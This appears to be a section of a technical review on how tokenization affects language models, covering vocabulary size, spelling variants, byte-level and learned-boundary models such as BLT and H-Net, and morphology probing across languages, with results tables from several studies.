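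A task that depends on form can benefit from a larger vocabulary because variants get their own tokens. "Jumper", the British word for a sweater, and the misspelling "teh" became single tokens only with a vocabulary of 64,000. Such tokens are direct clues to who wrote the text. But the advantage of 64,000 tokens over 32,000 was only 0.4 points, with one trained model per setting, so it could be due to chance.

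Pre-tokenization made the largest difference. Models did worst when tokens could cross word boundaries freely, whether or not the task depended on form. GPT-2's rules keep letters apart from punctuation, which leaves more room in the vocabulary for ordinary words. They gave the best results on tasks where spelling should not matter (76.6, compared with 76.0 for Llama 3's rules). Llama 3's rules let one punctuation mark join the letters after it, so the "'all" in "y'all" can be a token. They gave the best results on tasks that depend on form, but by only 0.2 points.

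The text used to build the vocabulary mattered least. A tokenizer built from Twitter posts, which keeps "lmao" whole, scored 63.4 on the tasks that depend on form, and one built from Wikipedia scored 62.8. When Wegmann and colleagues trained the BERT models on books and web pages instead, the Wikipedia tokenizer scored higher than the Twitter one. The smallest vocabulary had an advantage on typos in both experiments, so that result is more reliable.

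The two kinds of task favor different settings, so a general measure such as the number of tokens can't identify the best tokenizer for both. More tokens went with lower scores on tasks about meaning (a correlation of −0.45) and higher scores on tasks about form (0.37). Wegmann and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each task, using only which tokens appeared in a text. Its scores predicted the BERT results much better, with a correlation of 0.86 for both kinds of task.

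### Tolerating a variant and knowing the rule

A model may understand both "flavour" and "flavor" without knowing that British English often writes -our where American English writes -or. TokSuite tests only understanding, because a model can answer a misspelled question correctly without noticing the mistake. *LiteToken* partly separates understanding from knowledge of spelling patterns by also asking models to find and correct the misspelled word. However, a model can do this if it knows how that one word is spelled, without knowing a pattern that covers many words.

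A preference for one spelling can also have causes other than a rule or the tokenizer. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American forms generally take fewer tokens, but all ten models tested also predicted them more easily when both forms had the same number of tokens. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the matched spellings in the six collections of training text examined. Asking for British English made models use more British forms but did not always overcome the American default.

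The best test of the rule uses invented words. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, gave Google's T5 model a sentence such as "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and compared the probabilities of "harbour" and "harbor" in the gap. They repeated this with invented pairs, such as "glavour" and "glavor". The table shows the average probability of the British spelling when the two spellings were the only options.

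| First word in the sentence | Real second word | Invented second word |
|---|---|---|
| American spelling | 14% | 32% |
| British spelling | 61% | 44% |

A British first word raised the probability of a British spelling by 47 percentage points for real words but by only 12 for invented ones. T5 had apparently learned mostly which familiar words occur together and only a little about the spelling patterns they share. The test had just ten invented pairs, and T5 is an old model with 770 million parameters. Nielsen and colleagues didn't vary the tokenizer, so the result doesn't show whether the way T5 splits words caused the weakness. The TokSuite models would allow a more direct test because they differ only in their tokenizers.

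## Do larger models, or models without a fixed tokenizer, escape the limits?

Most of the experiments described so far used small models with subword tokens. A much larger model might learn even the patterns that its tokenizer obscures, and a model that reads bytes receives every letter directly.

### What fades with size and data

Several effects of tokenization shrink in larger models. In Lesci and colleagues' experiment, the advantage a string gets from having its own token fell from 2.9 nats to about 1. The gap in word-form scores between the two SlotPrice tokenizers roughly halved, and in TokSuite the largest model lost less than half as much accuracy to English misspellings as the smallest. But duplicated tokens increased the amount of text needed by about the same proportion in Schäfer and colleagues' larger model as in their smaller one.

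More training text also helps with some skills and not others. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) compared two subword models with eight billion parameters and the same tokenizer. They trained one on a trillion tokens, and the other, Meta's Llama 3.1, had about 16 times as much training text. The third model in the table is their Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which reads bytes and was trained on the same dataset as the first. All scores are percentages.

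| Test | Subwords, 1 trillion tokens | Subwords, 16 trillion tokens | BLT, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how a text continues | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| The same, with altered letters | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Writing a word's pronunciation | 11.8 | 18.9 | 13.0 |
| CUTE (spelling and editing) | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |

The extra training text helped as much as reading bytes did when letters were altered, and it helped more with pronunciation. Only the CUTE score did not improve, and Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that subword models can't easily learn about letters from more data.

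The CUTE scores are poor evidence for that, because the subword models seem not to have followed the prompts. Both scored zero when asked whether a word contains a given letter, although random guessing would be right about half the time. The first model spelled only 1.1% of words correctly, while a larger Llama model spelled 99.5% of English words correctly in EXECUTE.

*Byte Language Models* shows more clearly how CUTE scores change with model size. Its subword models scored 69.9% at 200 million parameters and 80.8% at three billion, while byte models trained on about the same text scored above 99% at every size. The gap narrowed from 29 points to 19. These scores are very high for such small models, so the models were probably trained on similar exercises.

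Training on similar exercises can improve a model's score on a test more than changing its tokenizer. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open subword model with seven billion parameters, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. Olmo 3 scored 56.9% on CUTE. It scored 72.9% after further training on the conversion data with its usual tokens, and Bolmo scored 78.6%. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports that exercises like those in CUTE made up only 0.04% of that data. About three quarters of Bolmo's improvement over the original Olmo 3 therefore needed no change of tokenizer.

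Larger models also tend to have larger vocabularies, which can hurt their performance. As vocabulary size increased, BPE fell further behind Unigram in Vemula and colleagues' Telugu experiment, and Wegmann and colleagues' models handled typos less well. But GPT-4o's larger vocabulary gave it more informative tokens than GPT-4 in many non-Latin scripts.

### The price of reading bytes

A byte-level model works like any other language model but has a vocabulary of only 256 byte values. It receives "dogs" as 100, 111, 103, 115 and "cats" as 99, 97, 116, 115, so both words end in 115, the byte for s. That byte also appears in "bus" and "sand", so the model has to learn when 115 marks a plural.

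Reading text letter by letter helps with some skills more than others. Character models learned to recognize words very early in training. But ByT5 lost almost as much accuracy as the average model in TokSuite, and transformers that read single sounds didn't extend a Spanish verb pattern to invented verbs the way people do.

The main drawback of byte models is that they have to process longer sequences. A subword token covers four to five bytes of English on average, so a byte model processes at least four times as many positions for the same text. Pagnoni and colleagues point out that most of the computation in large models happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In Edman and Fraser's experiments with models of about 400 million parameters, the subword model trained 3.2 times as fast as the byte model and generated text 3.6 times as fast.

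In *Byte Language Models*, byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. Byte models do more computation on each stretch of text, which mainly explains their advantage at equal size. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers ran text through the subword models' layers four times. The byte models also had two training aids that the standard subword models lacked.

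*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared a byte-level transformer with a subword model, using equal amounts of text and computation. Under these constraints, the byte-level transformer could have only 210 million parameters, compared with 760 million for the subword model. It scored much lower, averaging 44.1% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for the subword model.

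Studies like these usually compare predictions in bits per byte, which is less neutral than it looks. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. Its score is

bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ |V|

An untrained byte model that gives its 256 possible tokens equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per byte. An untrained model using GPT-2's tokenizer spreads its probability over 50,257 tokens, so its loss is about 15.6 bits per token. Those tokens average about 4.6 bytes each, which makes the loss about 3.4 bits per byte. On English text, BPE's starting loss per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

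A lower bits-per-byte score still means that a trained model gives the text a higher probability, but we can infer little from it about how well the model handles grammar. Across 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of 0.02 between bits per byte and BLiMP scores, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.31. The correlation may be weak partly because the models' BLiMP scores were close together, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

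### mT5 and ByT5

Google's mT5 and ByT5 can be compared fairly directly on how well they capture word structure. Both are multilingual versions of T5 trained on the same collection of text, but mT5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 subwords and ByT5 reads bytes. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, trained probes to identify the number, tense, gender or case of words in 17 languages. Each of the 43 tasks had 2,000 training words and 200 test words. The table shows the percentage that probes got right using each model's last layer. It also includes fastText, which ignores the surrounding sentence, for comparison.

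| | mT5 | ByT5 | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 82.6 | 82.9 | 77.5 |
| Number | 93.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 |
| Tense | 80.3 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| Gender | 76.9 | 85.2 | 77.6 |
| Case | 71.5 | 69.2 | 55.5 |
| Turkish | 94.8 | 83.7 | 78.3 |
| Hindi | 67.8 | 87.5 | 58.0 |

ByT5 and mT5 have almost identical overall scores, and ByT5 did 11 points worse in Turkish. If subword tokens were a serious obstacle to encoding morphology, ByT5 should have done clearly better, especially in a language like Turkish with long chains of endings. Its large advantage in Hindi may be weak evidence about tokenization in general, since mT5 did unusually badly on gender in Hindi and Latvian, and the two models were about equal on gender in the other languages. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

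The models differed more in where they encoded the information. ByT5's embeddings contained less of it than mT5's, but ByT5's scores rose sharply in the next layers and eventually caught up with mT5's. Dang and colleagues suggest that a byte model needs more layers to capture morphology.

The probing method makes some delay inevitable for ByT5. It used the model's state at a word's last token, which for ByT5 is one byte. Before any processing, the state for "books" therefore contains only the "s", whereas mT5's last token might be the whole word. ByT5 has to use some of its layers to combine letters into words, which mT5's tokenizer has already done. ByT5's developers allowed for this by giving the part that reads the input three times as many layers as the part that writes the output.

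### Boundaries where the next letter is hard to guess

Newer byte models save computation by grouping bytes as they read. Small networks handle the individual bytes, while a much larger one runs only once per group. BLT chooses its groups, called patches, in this way:

1. A separate small byte model reads the text and estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v.
2. It computes the entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which measures how uncertain it is. Four equally likely bytes give 2 bits. If one has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.
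3. A new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold. Another version starts one wherever the entropy rises sharply from one byte to the next.
4. A small encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector, and the large network processes the vectors.
5. A small decoder uses the results to predict the next bytes one at a time.

In one example from Pagnoni and colleagues, "George R.R. Martin" is split into two patches, "G" and the rest of the name, because the name is easy to guess after the first two letters. Raising the threshold makes patches longer and reduces the large network's computation.

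BLT sets each boundary using only the text before it, so after the same words, it groups "book" the same way whether "s" or "ing" comes next. BPE may split the start of a word differently depending on its ending. But BLT can also group the same word differently, forming larger patches when earlier text has made the word predictable. Pagnoni and colleagues saw patches grow in repetitive material such as multiple-choice questions, and reset the small model's context at each new line to limit this.

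Reading bytes doesn't guarantee that a model can manipulate them. BLT spelled words almost perfectly (99.9%) but often failed to edit them. It inserted letters correctly 7.6% of the time and deleted them correctly 35.9% of the time, close to the results for the subword model trained on the same amount of text (7.5% and 34.6%). It was much better than that model at replacing letters (48.7% against 0.4%).

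### Boundaries where neighboring letters differ

H-Net, the model that Hwang and colleagues designed, learns its boundaries together with everything else. An encoder reads the bytes and produces a vector for each. Two learned maps turn the vector for the current byte into q_t and the vector for the previous byte into k_{t−1}, and the boundary score is

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

where cos is cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.8, the score is 0.1. If it is −0.6, the score is 0.8. H-Net starts a new group whenever the score is at least 0.5, and passes only the vectors at these boundaries to the main network.

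Such yes-or-no decisions are hard to train, because a slight change in a score usually leaves the boundary where it was and gives the training program no sign of which direction is better. H-Net therefore blends the main network's output ẑ_t for each group with the blended output for the group before it:

z̄_t = p_t ẑ_t + (1 − p_t) z̄_{t−1}

A boundary score of 1 separates the groups fully, while a score of 0.5 mixes them equally, so small changes in the score now affect the predictions. Without this step, the share of boundaries fluctuated widely during training. A penalty also keeps that share near a chosen target, since the model could otherwise make every byte its own group or create hardly any groups.

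On English text, H-Net learned to put most of its boundaries at spaces without a rule requiring it. A version with two levels of grouping also placed boundaries at the first few letters of words, and its second level joined phrases such as "such as" and "the backbone". With equal computation, the two-level model scored 55.5% on the general benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for the subword model.

H-Net also handled altered text better than the subword model. On four-option questions about how a text continues, it averaged 38.0% when the letters were altered, compared with 30.9% for the subword model. The gap was slightly larger in models of 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters (40.9% against 32.3%), so size did not close it over this range. But much of the advantage came from unusual capitalization. When the whole text was in capitals, the smaller H-Net scored 57.1% and the subword model 38.9%. When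 letters were randomly dropped, they scored 32.1% and 29.9%. The plain byte transformer averaged 30.7%, no better than the subword model, although it had also done much worse on the original questions.

### Grouping can hide the letters again

BLT's trouble with editing may come from grouping bytes. Edman and Fraser trained models that read bytes but ran some of their layers only once per word, and varied where those layers were. They then trained the models further on CUTE exercises alone, or on ordinary text with 1% exercises mixed in. The table shows CUTE scores for the larger models, which have 24 layers. In the three grouped designs, 18 of those layers work on words.

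| Design | After exercises only | After 1% exercises | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| Byte and word layers interleaved | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| Word layers in the middle | 91.6 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| Word layers early, as in BLT and Bolmo | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Subword tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 |

With enough training on the exercises, every byte-reading design learned them about twice as well as the subword model. When the exercises were a small part of the training, as they would be for a real chatbot, two of the three grouped designs did worse than subwords. The interleaved design kept about half of the pure byte model's advantage over subwords and trained in half the time.

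In smaller models, the attention part of a layer mattered much more than the feed-forward part. A model with 10 of its 12 layers operating on words scored zero even after training only on the exercises. Restoring attention between individual bytes, which lets each byte take in information from others, raised the score to 64.0%, while restoring only the feed-forward part raised it to 1.4%. These tests were in English, where spaces make it easy to group letters into words.

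Bolmo keeps much of its old tokenizer. A subword tokenizer might put a boundary after the r in "Wor!" but not in "World!", so its boundaries depend on the characters that follow. To imitate this, Minixhofer and colleagues let Bolmo use one byte past a possible boundary when it processes a prompt. They also add the old embedding of the longest subword ending at each byte to that byte's embedding. The conversion took 39.3 billion tokens of training, less than 1% of what is typically used to train a model from scratch, but the result is a compromise between bytes and subwords.

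Byte models without any built-in grouping also seem to form larger units. *Byte Language Models* tested a billion-parameter model on copying strings of English words written without spaces. In the model's middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions, mostly near the ends of words, and returned to the same position while the model wrote several letters.

They then averaged the model's internal states over groups of about four bytes in 7 of its 28 layers. Its benchmark results hardly changed, although the same averaging badly damaged a subword model. A byte model can evidently do part of its processing on larger units that it built itself. The experiment doesn't show whether those units are morphemes, because the copied strings consisted of whole words.

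### A Tamil word cut correctly, then wrongly

The August 2026 study *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* tracked learned token boundaries during training in 18 languages. It used small subword segmental models (SSLMs), which, like Meyer's SubSegGPT, learn these boundaries as they train. The researchers used text equivalent to 250,000 English sentences for each language and compared the learned boundaries with the MorphScore data.

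In every language, agreement with morphemes changed quickly at first, then fluctuated before settling. The fluctuations were largest in agglutinative languages. Final F1 scores ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, with English at about 0.5. H-Net's scores stayed below 0.1 in all 18 languages, as expected of a model that mostly groups whole words.

In English, the model first cut "reaping" into rea + ping, then settled on the correct reap + ing. In Tamil, it had found the correct cut of *vakuttu* ("having divided"), vaku + ttu, by step 450, but by step 7,150 it had switched to the incorrect va + kutt + u. Indonesian showed a similar decline.

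Some of these errors occur because the model allows no piece longer than five characters. The Indonesian root *cerita* ("story") has six letters, so the model had to split it, and it cut off the c. On the Hindi word for "workers", the model lost points for cutting between the parts meaning "work" and "doer". That cut makes good sense, but the reference marks only the boundary before the ending. The five-character limit can't explain the Tamil error, since both correct pieces are short enough. The final -u is a separate vowel sign in Tamil script that ends many words, so it may be a convenient unit for prediction.

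These experiments can't show that morphemes are bad units for language models, because an SSLM always reads its context as single characters. Its cuts affect only how it predicts the next piece, so it can learn from the letters that a word is plural, wherever it cuts. In an ordinary model, the cuts also determine the input. The results do count against the narrower claim that morphemes are the units that make text easiest to predict, although they come from models with about two million parameters.

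The researchers also tested whether the learned cuts help an ordinary model. They cut text with an SSLM, trained standard tokenizers on the result, and used those tokenizers in BERT models with 12 million parameters. The table gives their results with BPE in Telugu.

| Text cut beforehand by | Parts of speech (F1) | Names (F1) | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 94.7 | 66.3 |
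| SSLM | 88.4 | 94.4 | 66.8 |
| Morfessor | 89.1 | 94.7 | 69.2 |

The SSLM's cuts made almost no difference, while Morfessor's helped with sentence structure. The study also reports that SSLM cuts lowered perplexity in Telugu from 9.9 to 2.9, but perplexity is averaged per token, which favors small pieces. Another tokenizer in the study reached a perplexity near 1, the best possible score, in Hindi but scored 18 points below BPE on sentence structure.

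Learned cuts also take more compute to train. Meyer's SubSegDeBERTa needed about five times as many GPU hours as the ordinary version. It did better than the ordinary model on BLiMP at 100 million words, but not on tasks with fine-tuning, where it averaged 70.4% and the ordinary model 70.9%.

### Random cuts during training

A much less demanding option is to keep the tokenizer but vary how it splits the same word. BPE-dropout does this by skipping some merges at random. In the toy vocabulary built from "newest" and "widest", "lowest" normally becomes low + est·, but it becomes low + est + · if the tokenizer skips the third merge. Training on both versions gives the model more evidence about how its tokens are related.

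In the 18-language study's BERT experiments, BPE-dropout scored lower than ordinary BPE on each of four tasks in each of three languages, by 3.8 points on average. The loss was largest for sentence structure, where it exceeded seven points in English and Telugu. The models may have been too small to benefit, because random splitting makes each token rarer. In Kaushal and Mahowald's experiments, too much random splitting also left word embeddings with less information about letters. A lower dropout rate or a larger model might therefore give a different result.
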